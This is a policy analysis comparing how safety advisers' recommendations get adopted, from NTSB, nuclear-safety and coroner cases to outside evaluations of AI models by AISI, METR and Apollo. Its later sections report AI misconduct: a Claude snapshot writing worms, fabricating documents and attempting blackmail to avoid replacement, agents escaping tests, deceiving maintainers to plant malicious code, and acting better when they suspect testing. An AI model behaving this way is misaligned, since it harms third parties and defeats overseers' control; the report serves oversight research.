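Tracking relies on the recipient's willingness to talk, but Congress has required recipients to answer some advisers. When the NTSB sends a recommendation to the Transportation Department, federal law gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to reply in writing. The reply must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, adopt part of it or refuse, and must include a timetable for any action and reasons for any refusal.

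The Energy Department has a stricter obligation. It runs the sites where the United States builds and dismantles nuclear weapons, and it largely regulates their safety itself. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to give the department independent advice, but the board can't shut a site down. The board's position is unusually close to an AI evaluator's, because it advises the organisation that both runs the dangerous operation and decides whether that operation is safe enough.

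When the board publishes a recommendation, the Secretary of Energy normally has 45 days to accept or reject it. A Secretary who accepts has another 90 days to produce a plan for carrying it out. If the work will take more than a year, the Secretary has to tell Congress why it will take that long and when it will finish. If the Secretary rejects the recommendation, the board can reaffirm it, and the Secretary must then make a final decision and explain it to Congress.

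A required plan lets everybody see when a department falls behind on advice it has accepted. Most duties to respond lack this check, so a department can accept advice in a letter and then forget about it. GAO long ago warned its own auditors that acceptance does not ensure results. In 1994 the safety board urged the Energy Department to stabilise plutonium and other materials that the end of the Cold War had left in unsafe storage. The department agreed and wrote a plan with dates that the board could hold it to, but it missed so many of them that the board issued a further recommendation on the same subject in 2000.

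Recipients generally find it easier to report on advice than to follow it. A 2019 law requires federal agencies to list their open audit recommendations when they ask Congress for money. GAO's *Audit Recommendations* (2023) found that 20 of 24 agencies had generally included the required information. The other four had listed their recommendations without giving the status of each. An agency could comply fully with this law and still leave every recommendation open.

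A duty to respond also doesn't remove the obstacles that kept the recipient from acting. The FAA, which is part of the Transportation Department, still has to justify the cost of a new rule when the NTSB recommends it. After a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway in Kentucky in 2006 and crashed, killing 49 people, the NTSB sent the FAA 11 recommendations. The FAA carried out most of them. But according to Featherston and colleagues, it applied two of the changes only to airlines and not to other flights for hire, including one about equipment that warns pilots when they line up on the wrong runway.

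### Coroners' warnings and the Grenfell Tower fire

Coroners in England and Wales investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths. A coroner who believes that similar deaths could occur must send a report to whoever has the power to prevent them, often a hospital, a company or a government department. The recipient has 56 days to reply, either saying what it has done or plans to do, or explaining why it will do nothing. It faces no penalty for failing to reply, and the coroner has no power to order a change or to check later whether it happened.

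*Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines* (France, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) examined 704 coroners' reports and found that 630 of the 1,245 replies legally required from recipients (51%) were missing from the judiciary's website. Some recipients may have sent replies that were never published, so the true response rate was probably higher than 49%. Even so, a legal duty with no penalty and little checking gave the public only about half of the required replies. These figures don't show how often recipients did what the coroner wanted.

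In the best-known failure, the recipient did reply. In July 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a block of flats in south London, spread across the outside of the building and killed six people. In March 2013 the coroner, Frances Kirkham, wrote to Eric Pickles, the minister responsible for building regulations in England. She recommended that his department review its guidance on fire safety in buildings, particularly on how fire spreads over external walls, and make it clear enough for the building trade to understand. She also asked the department to encourage landlords to fit sprinklers in existing tower blocks.

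Pickles replied within the deadline, saying that the department had commissioned research and expected to publish a new edition of the guidance in 2016 or 2017. The department owed the coroner nothing more under the rules then in force, an earlier version of the present ones. The new edition was not ready on 14 June 2017, when a fire spread up the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower in west London and killed 72 people.

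During those four years, a group of MPs and peers with an interest in fire safety wrote to ministers repeatedly about the review and got little back. They had no formal role, and the coroner's part had ended once she received a reply. The public inquiry into the fire reported in 2024 that the department had not treated the coroner's recommendation on the guidance with any urgency. It recommended that the government keep a public record, of the kind GAO already keeps, listing recommendations from coroners, parliamentary committees and inquiries, with the steps taken on each or the reasons for refusing it.

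Clearer guidance might not have prevented the Grenfell Tower disaster. The inquiry found that manufacturers had misled buyers about their products and that people working on the refurbishment misunderstood or neglected existing rules. But the contractors chose and installed the cladding between 2014 and 2016, so a prompt review could have reached them in time, though nobody can say how they would have responded.

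The effect of the second disaster, the Grenfell Tower fire, is easier to see. The government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new high-rise homes in 2018 and published a new edition of the guidance in 2019. It had known of the coroner's concerns for years, but now 72 people had died and the public was furious. Even a deadly fire does not guarantee action, though, because the advice that followed the fatal Lakanal House fire achieved very little.

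An AI developer could treat a duty to respond the same way, by thanking the evaluator, announcing that it is studying the problem, and launching the model while the study continues. Meta's promise to answer its Oversight Board within 60 days has the same weakness. A more useful duty would require the developer to give a date for the fix and say whether it will release the model before then. Someone would also need to be assigned to check on that date whether the problem has been fixed.

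### Train control after Chatsworth

Positive train control automatically stops a train if the driver passes a red signal or goes too fast. The NTSB began to press for automatic train control after two trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, and included the idea in its first list of most wanted safety improvements in 1990. Crashes that such equipment could have prevented kept happening, including two in Maryland that killed 16 people in 1987 and 11 in 1996.

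For decades the railways installed the technology on only a few lines. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates them, told Congress in 2004 that the technology would cost far more than its safety benefits were worth. The regulator therefore had no case for a rule on its own figures, and the board's repeated advice did not change those figures.

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Investigators found that the driver had been sending text messages. Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act within weeks, and the president signed it on 16 October. It required railways to install positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain highly dangerous chemicals.

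Congress was already working on rail safety before the crash, and the House had passed its own version of the bill in 2007, so the law's quick passage doesn't show that the crash produced it. The crash probably made the requirement tougher and certainly made it harder to oppose. Previous fatal crashes had not led to a mandate, so the difference in 2008 may have been that a suitable bill was already close to passing. The NTSB spared legislators from having to work out what to ask for. One crash is not enough to measure how much each of these factors mattered.

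The law itself had a much clearer effect. The railways missed the 2015 deadline, and some threatened to stop running trains on the affected lines. Congress gave them until 2018, with extensions to 2020 for those that had made enough progress. Before the work was finished, trains without working equipment derailed in Philadelphia in 2015, killing eight people, and in Washington State in 2017, killing three. By the end of 2020 the railways were operating the system on all of the roughly 57,500 miles of track the law covered. They had spent billions of dollars on it, and given the regulator's calculations, they are very unlikely to have spent so much voluntarily.

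Legislation got the equipment installed after nearly forty years of advice had failed to, but it took another twelve years. Congress could also act despite the cost-benefit problem that had stopped the regulator. Neither tracking nor a duty to respond could have overcome that problem.

### The 2025 collision near Washington

A similar sequence is nearly complete in aviation. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB finished its investigation a year later and issued 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA.

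The most prominent recommendation concerned ADS-B In, a system that shows pilots nearby aircraft and can sound an alert. Aircraft in busy airspace must already broadcast their position, but they don't have to carry equipment that receives those broadcasts. The board calculated that the system could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before.

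The board had been pushing for traffic alerts in cockpits since at least 2008, according to Airways Magazine's *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations*. After a fatal collision between floatplanes in Alaska in 2019, the FAA agreed that such systems contribute to safety but declined to require them. In 2024 it told the board that it was not pursuing any further such requirements. So the duty to respond had produced answers, as intended, but not the ones the board wanted.

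Six months after the board issued its 50 recommendations, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained that "we are no closer today" to closing many of the safety gaps behind the collision. In *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (Homendy, 2026), she credited Congress with historic steps but noted that it had left for its summer break without acting on a final bill.

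In September the board rated 11 of the FAA's 33 replies unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*). It uses that label when an agency disagrees, proposes an alternative that would not solve the problem or takes too long. The other 22 replies did not necessarily report finished work. The FAA had made some changes, including issuing a directive to keep helicopters and planes apart and completing reviews of helicopter routes in four cities. The main purpose of requiring a reply is to learn what the agency has decided, but the board said the FAA had not indicated whether it intended to write a rule on ADS-B In.

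FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told Reuters in July that the agency could act on ADS-B In without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. He may have been avoiding a difficult decision, but his preference may also have been sensible, because airlines and private owners would find it harder to challenge a rule that Congress had ordered.

Congress took nearly two years to agree on that direction. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, but the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed under a fast-track procedure in the House. In April 2026 the House passed a broader bill by 396 votes to 10. On 7 December the leaders of the main committees announced a compromise that would require military and civilian aircraft in crowded airspace to carry ADS-B In, except on special high-security missions (ABC News, *Congress ready to vote on aviation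 safety reforms*, 2026). The deadline would be 2031 (Blair, *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan aviation safety deal following deadly 2025 crash*, 2026). Congress had not yet voted on the compromise when it was announced, and its sponsors expected to attach it to a large package of year-end legislation.

The order of events helps separate the board's influence from the collision's. The Senate passed its bill a month before the board issued the 50 recommendations, so they can't have caused that vote. The collision could have, and so could the victims' families, many of whom travelled to the Capitol several times to lobby for the reforms. But the board had recommended the bill's central requirement for years, and the later House bill tried to address all 50 recommendations. Congress seems to have acted because of the collision and the families, and to have based much of what it decided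 on the board's advice. Without the collision, the FAA probably wouldn't have revisited its 2024 answer for some time.

The compromise also adds follow-up tracking to the mandate. During sensitive missions, military and other government aircraft can switch off the signal that broadcasts their position, and the Army helicopter was flying without it on the night of the collision. The bill narrows that exception. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), it also requires a GAO report on how agencies use the exception before and after the change, audits of the FAA's oversight, and yearly compliance reviews of the agencies that use the exception. Congress evidently did not assume that agencies would follow the new rule just because it was law.

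If the airlines and the military meet the 2031 deadline, the change will come at least 23 years after the board first asked for it. An AI evaluator's ignored recommendations could likewise matter long after the launch they were meant to influence, if an AI system causes a disaster and legislators start looking for safeguards to require within weeks. Legislators are more likely to use advice that names a specific safeguard and shows which earlier incidents it would have prevented, as the NTSB's advice on trains did, than a general warning that models are becoming dangerous.

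## What AI developers fixed after outside evaluation

No law required OpenAI or Anthropic to fix the weaknesses that government testers found in their AI systems in 2025, but both companies say they acted on the findings. Their engineers repaired software and rebuilt filters. After criticism from METR, Anthropic also revised, or agreed to revise, some of what it writes about its models' risks. None of these changes required delaying a launch. The Pentagon likewise found it easier to agree to more tests than to delay production.

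### Weaknesses that government testers found

In September 2025 the two companies described their voluntary work with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both companies gave the testers non-public tools and details of the safeguards, according to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

The fastest known repair was to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The US centre found two new flaws that could, under certain conditions, let an attacker control the agent's session and impersonate the user. The centre's trial attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a lawyer's summary of what the companies published.

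For comparison, software vendors took an average of 52 days in 2021 to fix the flaws Project Zero reported to them. OpenAI had an easier job than many of them because it runs the agent on its own servers and doesn't have to wait for users to install a patch. Still, OpenAI can't have spent long debating whether the flaws mattered.

AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent from helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI gave the testers versions of the models that would not refuse requests, and let them read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for danger. The testers found more than a dozen weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed the products, how it enforces its usage policies, and how it trains its classifiers, which are models that flag dangerous text. Whittaker doesn't say whether OpenAI fixed every weakness, so the adoption rate is unknown.

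Both institutes attacked several successive versions of the filters Anthropic uses to screen what people ask Claude and what it answers. They found multiple ways past the filters, including "universal" ones that work for many different harmful requests. Anthropic made targeted improvements and changed the filters' architecture. Blocking a single attack doesn't require admitting a larger problem, so the redesign suggests that the testers convinced Anthropic's engineers there was one. Testing more than one version also let the institutes check whether earlier repairs had worked.

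OpenAI and Anthropic had little reason to invent accounts of outsiders breaking their safeguards, and the fixes closely match the findings, so the testers very likely at least sped up the fixes. But the companies chose which findings to describe. If either had decided that a weakness was too expensive to fix, it would probably have left that out of a post about successful collaboration. AISI's own page mostly refers readers to the companies' accounts.

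It is also unclear how many of the fixes came before launch. Whittaker says access before deployment made repairs faster, but doesn't separate fixes made before launch from those made after. The institutes mostly reported faults that engineers could repair while the launch went ahead, whereas Apollo Research advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4.

Testing a filter also doesn't show that the company has turned it on everywhere. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that a setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking and logging of dangerous biological content on a system its contractors used. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later had a Claude model search the transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378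 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. An outside team attacking the filters through Anthropic's public products could not have found the gap.

### METR's reviews of sabotage risk

METR has mainly influenced developers' documents. It checks Anthropic's risk reports against the evidence, some of it confidential. The first such review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk very low but not negligible, and METR agreed.

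METR said its follow-up questions had helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about training methods that might make the models' written reasoning harder to monitor. A count of adopted recommendations would miss this, because METR had only asked questions. Noticing the miscommunications did not solve the wider problem. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Mowshowitz lists the exposure of models' reasoning to grading pressure among the problems that Anthropic disclosed. Such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader.

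METR (2026) next reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, assessing both the version written on 11 February and a revision it received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the revision. It again agreed that the risk was very low, but in its review of the February version it called several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR would also have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

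### The survey of 16 employees

METR's most detailed public review concerns another part of Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered the danger that AI could take over scientific research, including AI research, and speed it up beyond anyone's control. It argued that the risk of a catastrophe was very low because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to settle the question, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

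The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, so even if everyone chose it, the result could not show that the chance was very low.

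Five employees at first gave a different answer. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* suggested saying instead that, after the follow-up, fifteen participants had put the chance below 50% and one had not directly answered.

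METR also worried about how Anthropic had conducted the survey. Anthropic told employees in the introduction that the survey was a main input for ruling the danger in or out, and the table with the crucial question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though METR had only summaries of those conversations.

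The review officially began on 6 March 2026. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two versions, one on the risk report as it stood and one on the report with the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR published both versions on 8 May. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions.

METR graded its objections by how much they affected the main conclusion. A critical issue would have made METR disagree with that conclusion, while a significant one raised real doubt about a claim without overturning it.

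| Severity | Original review | Updated review |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0 | 0 |
| Significant | 5 | 4 |
| Minor | 4 | 3 |

METR dropped two issues because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording. The significant one was the miscounted employee, and the minor one was that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements the survey asked about, which made the result sound slightly stronger.

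Anthropic could deal with two of the nine issues (22%) by editing a few words. Several of the others needed a better survey. METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields, and it thought Anthropic had overlooked the serious possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research while people still chose its direction. Anthropic could have started to answer these objections in writing, but METR anticipated no such changes when it updated its review.

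This is still good evidence that METR changed the document. METR identified specific errors, and the two versions of the review distinguish the corrections it expected from what Anthropic was leaving alone. These corrections count as corrected documents, the weakest kind of change on the scale of outcomes.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It also relied on its own test results and on the fact that Opus 4.6 had been on the market for months without credible reports that it was automating any dangerous field of research. With only the original risk report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion, and without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information.

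Much of the reassurance thus came from releasing the model and seeing what happened. An evaluator who has to advise before launch lacks that evidence and might reasonably reach a different conclusion from the same survey. METR's review was also out of date in one respect before it came out, because it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. Mowshowitz judges the jump in ability between the two models to be equivalent to several ordinary releases.

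From 29 April, two days after METR delivered its two versions, Anthropic's policy let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers. A company is unlikely to write and approve a governance change in two days, so if METR influenced the change, it more plausibly did so through the earlier discussions. The trust did not use this power for the August report, but METR reviewed parts of that report anyway.

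### How much of METR's advice Anthropic took

METR made four main recommendations:

1. Survey more people, and describe how much access they had to the model and for how long.
2. Offer finer answers, such as a chance below 1%, or let people enter any percentage.
3. Word the survey neutrally.
4. Report other evidence that could reveal faster progress earlier. METR's examples were algorithmic efficiency (roughly, how much computing power it takes to get a given result) and spending on AI research.

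Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. The report covers Model 2, an unreleased system more capable than any the company had announced, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

The report also included results from CoBench, which Mowshowitz describes as a test of whether a model can find the cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The company also compared its models' scores on an index of general capability with the earlier trend. In September it went further, announcing that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work and giving three measurements of the pace of progress (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26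 percent of its AI R&D work*).

These indicators meet METR's general recommendation, though they are not the particular ones it suggested. It is much less certain that METR caused the change, because Anthropic was already watching for signs of acceleration in February and had privately shared some of its capability-index results with METR. Anthropic also needed to replace the tests its models had outgrown.

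Whether Anthropic followed the three recommendations about the survey is harder to establish. Mowshowitz writes that substantial numbers of engineers now say AI could replace junior employees within several months. That is close to what the February survey asked, but the description doesn't include how many people Anthropic consulted or what answers they could give. BestHub's *Anthropic Warns* mentions a survey of 130 staff in May 2026. That survey measured how much more productive people felt, so it isn't a larger version of the February survey, but it suggests that Anthropic could have found more than 16 respondents.

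Anthropic adopted one of METR's four recommendations, and whether it adopted the other three is undetermined, so the adoption rate is between 25% and 100%. The share that Anthropic adopted because of METR could be as low as zero. METR could narrow the range of possible adoption rates by publishing the status of each recommendation when it reviews the next report, as GAO does for its recommendations to federal agencies.

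Anthropic also addressed one of METR's larger objections. Its February argument had focused on full automation, while METR was worried about AI that merely made research much faster. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) included an updated threshold for automated AI research. The company now treats it as a possible early warning if AI doubles the pace of progress compared with the pace before AI began to help. However, Anthropic may have had its own reasons for the update.

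### Disagreement over the new threshold

The new threshold quickly led to another disagreement. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by a factor of less than two. It was less certain in the private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

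METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The review drew on a much deeper investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

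METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. These estimates don't settle whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. If progress had doubled and AI accounted for 70% of the increase, for example, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.7 times the earlier rate. But AI was probably already giving researchers some help in the earlier period, which would make its total contribution larger. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold.

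Anthropic plans to have several protections ready by the time its models reach the threshold, including ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers and complete logs of critical AI development, which AI systems search for signs of trouble. It also wants its own testers to be better at finding ways past its safeguards than all the participants in its public bug bounty programme combined. In August, Mowshowitz thought the company was not close to finishing all this. If METR is right about the threshold, Anthropic is behind its own schedule. METR made its view public only a month ago, so it is too early to tell whether Anthropic will speed up the work.

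Developers also give evaluators feedback. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that METR made small changes to its text after Anthropic commented on it. They describe these as wording changes, clarifications and an improvement in method, and say that none of their conclusions changed. A developer's comments can correct mistakes, but they could also soften a review.

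A METR staff member also looked for ways around the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of AI and found several new weaknesses, but Anthropic reported that none was as severe as those it already knew about. Outsiders might achieve more by asking why the known weaknesses remain and when Anthropic will fix them than by finding them again.

### After the tests of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI, a government tester, ran 122 tests of AI agents' hacking abilities. In ten of them, agents took unauthorised actions, some of which affected real people and systems outside the test. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) gives a total of 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models were already on sale when AISI got these results.

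In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake online identities and tried to persuade one of the maintainers to approve the code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no harm from any of the incidents. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. Ordinary customers would not have had the same setup.

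The tests, run with the filters off, showed that the model would deceive and attack strangers to complete a task. Changing that behavior generally means training a model differently, so Anthropic had no single flaw to patch.

Anthropic's October 2026 account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, from the same month, AISI replayed the scenario and found that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving better because they suspect they are being watched.

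It is also unclear whether the July tests caused the improvement. The newer models might have behaved better anyway, since Anthropic was already trying to reduce this sort of conduct. One easy remedy, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person, did not make it attack less in the replays, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

Other incidents were putting pressure on Anthropic at the same time. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found a problem its monitoring had missed. According to Mowshowitz, its models had had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation and had hacked real websites in three incidents.

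In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In the spring, METR had criticized weak supporting claims but had not asked Anthropic to change the "very low" rating for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic did not change it. The August rating covered newer and more capable models, which may also help explain the increase. But the sequence resembles that in rail and aviation safety, where advisers' arguments had more influence after something had gone wrong.

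The British government has not made testing compulsory in response. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July, before AISI's tests later that month, that legislation could eventually form part of its approach. He also said that AISI already got access to recent leading models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. Mythos 5 had been available for weeks when it attacked a real project in AISI's July tests, so early access does not guarantee that testers will see a model's worst behaviour before launch.

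The table lists the main cases. It cannot show how often developers ignore findings, because most entries come from companies or evaluators that chose to publish them.

| Finding | Change | Timing | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre: two flaws in ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI fixed both | Within one business day | OpenAI, summarised by Whittaker |
| AISI: more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards | Changes to products, policy enforcement and classifier training | By September 2025; share fixed before launch unknown | OpenAI, summarised by Whittaker |
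| Both institutes: ways past Anthropic's filters | New architecture and targeted improvements | Over several versions, by September 2025 | Anthropic, summarised by Whittaker |
| METR: one survey answer miscounted and one word missing | Corrections expected to the February 2026 risk report | After launch | METR |
| METR: survey too weak to support the conclusion | Other indicators added; changes to the survey undetermined | August 2026, after launch | Mowshowitz |
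| METR: acceleration without full automation overlooked | Doubling of the pace of progress treated as an early warning | By August 2026 | Mowshowitz |
| AISI: unauthorised attacks by Mythos 5 | Newer models attacked less, but more often said they were being tested | By October 2026, after launch | AISI |

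## Releases that were withheld, restricted or went ahead

An evaluator needs far more influence to change a launch than to get a weakness patched, because engineers can repair a filter in a few days, but a developer that holds back a model can lose customers and revenue. There is no public case in which an outside evaluator's advice clearly stopped or postponed the launch of a leading AI model. Developers have cancelled, delayed and restricted releases, but usually because their own staff had found problems or because the US government stepped in.

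### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research gave the most direct known advice against a release. Before launching Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early version of the model, saved partway through training, for sabotage and deception.

Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. In some tests, the snapshot tried to write self-spreading computer worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, all to undermine its developers. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But the snapshot schemed so often when deception was useful that Apollo wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

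Anthropic printed this advice in the system card it published with the finished model, and Fortune (2025) reported it two days after the launch. Anthropic literally followed the advice, because it released a later version than the one Apollo had tested. This doesn't mean much, since developers normally keep training a model after an early snapshot. It matters more whether Anthropic fixed what Apollo objected to, and whether it would have done so without Apollo.

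Anthropic said Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had already seen. It attributed most of the scheming to the snapshot's tendency to obey harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model before customers use it. Most of Apollo's tests used a system prompt that told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost".

While investigating this problem, Anthropic's staff found that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They restored it and made several other changes to the training, because they didn't think the missing dataset was the only cause. In one set of tests, Anthropic asked the model to run apps that would deceive their users, such as a medical advice service that sold sham products. The early snapshots complied almost every time, while the released model complied about as rarely as earlier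 Claude models.

The repair therefore probably removed much of what had alarmed Apollo, but Anthropic had no Apollo test results for the final model to confirm this before the launch. It relied on similar scenarios in its own automated audits, which led it to believe that the model now behaved roughly like others on the market. A commenter quoted in the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it "a strange choice" not to hire Apollo again for the final version, but liked the system card overall and thought that companies which admitted no such risks were far worse.

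Some of the worrying behaviour remained. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails said the replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced, and it found such extreme behaviour rare elsewhere. Claude Opus 4 also tended to continue an escape from Anthropic's servers if it believed one was already under way. Anthropic trained against this too late to remove most of it, and relied on its security to prevent a real escape.

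This case belongs under added safeguards on the scale of outcomes, and Apollo deserves only a little of the credit. Anthropic's staff had seen the same fault and would very likely have fixed it anyway, although hearing about it from outsiders may have made the work more urgent. There is no sign that the launch date changed. It is unknown whether Anthropic also followed Apollo's advice against using the snapshot internally.

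Apollo more clearly affected the system card. Anthropic would probably have described the snapshot's faults anyway, but without Apollo, readers would not have learned that an independent tester considered those faults serious enough to advise against deployment.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The company gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. Anthropic identified the danger and chose the restriction itself.

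AISI published its findings on the model six days after the announcement, so publication cannot have caused the restriction. But AISI may have told Anthropic its findings before the announcement. The Star reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing, but doesn't give the date testing began.

AISI's findings could still have affected Anthropic's later decisions, such as how many organisations to admit and what safeguards to put on a public version. On 9 June Anthropic launched that version, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, as it explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. There is no public evidence of whether AISI influenced the design of those safeguards.

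The findings also helped outsiders judge whether the restriction was justified. A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising its power, so people had reason to be suspicious. Security experts widely cited AISI's results. Around the same time, AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network in much less than the 20 hours a skilled human hacker would usually need. Epoch AI, a research group, partly supported Anthropic in its June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but was unsure how much better the model was in practice at finding them.

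OpenAI took a similar approach to GPT-6 Astra, delaying it in August after a summer of incidents. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes those incidents as forcing companies to rethink some of their assumptions about safety. AISI's July tests could only have been a small part of the pressure on OpenAI, because an Anthropic model took most of the unauthorised actions in those tests and OpenAI's own agents had already broken into Hugging Face.

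On 1 September OpenAI announced that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The restriction was based on OpenAI's own rating of Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its framework. Astra was the first model to which OpenAI had given that rating. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the company began a phased release on 3 September, delaying wider access so that businesses could first fix their own weaknesses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also described stronger protections against hackers and against unauthorised actions by the model itself.

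OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on AISI's and Apollo's evaluations of the model. AISI found that in a minority of cases Astra went beyond its task even when the instructions made the limits explicit. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, some of these actions were simulated supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. Apollo's results were mixed, although Astra falsified data much less often than OpenAI's earlier Sol model. OpenAI published these findings on the day it launched Astra. Nothing made public connects them to any of the limits OpenAI placed on the release.

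### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after that launch, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had been aiming for an October release, according to the Wall Street Journal report that broke the news, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026).

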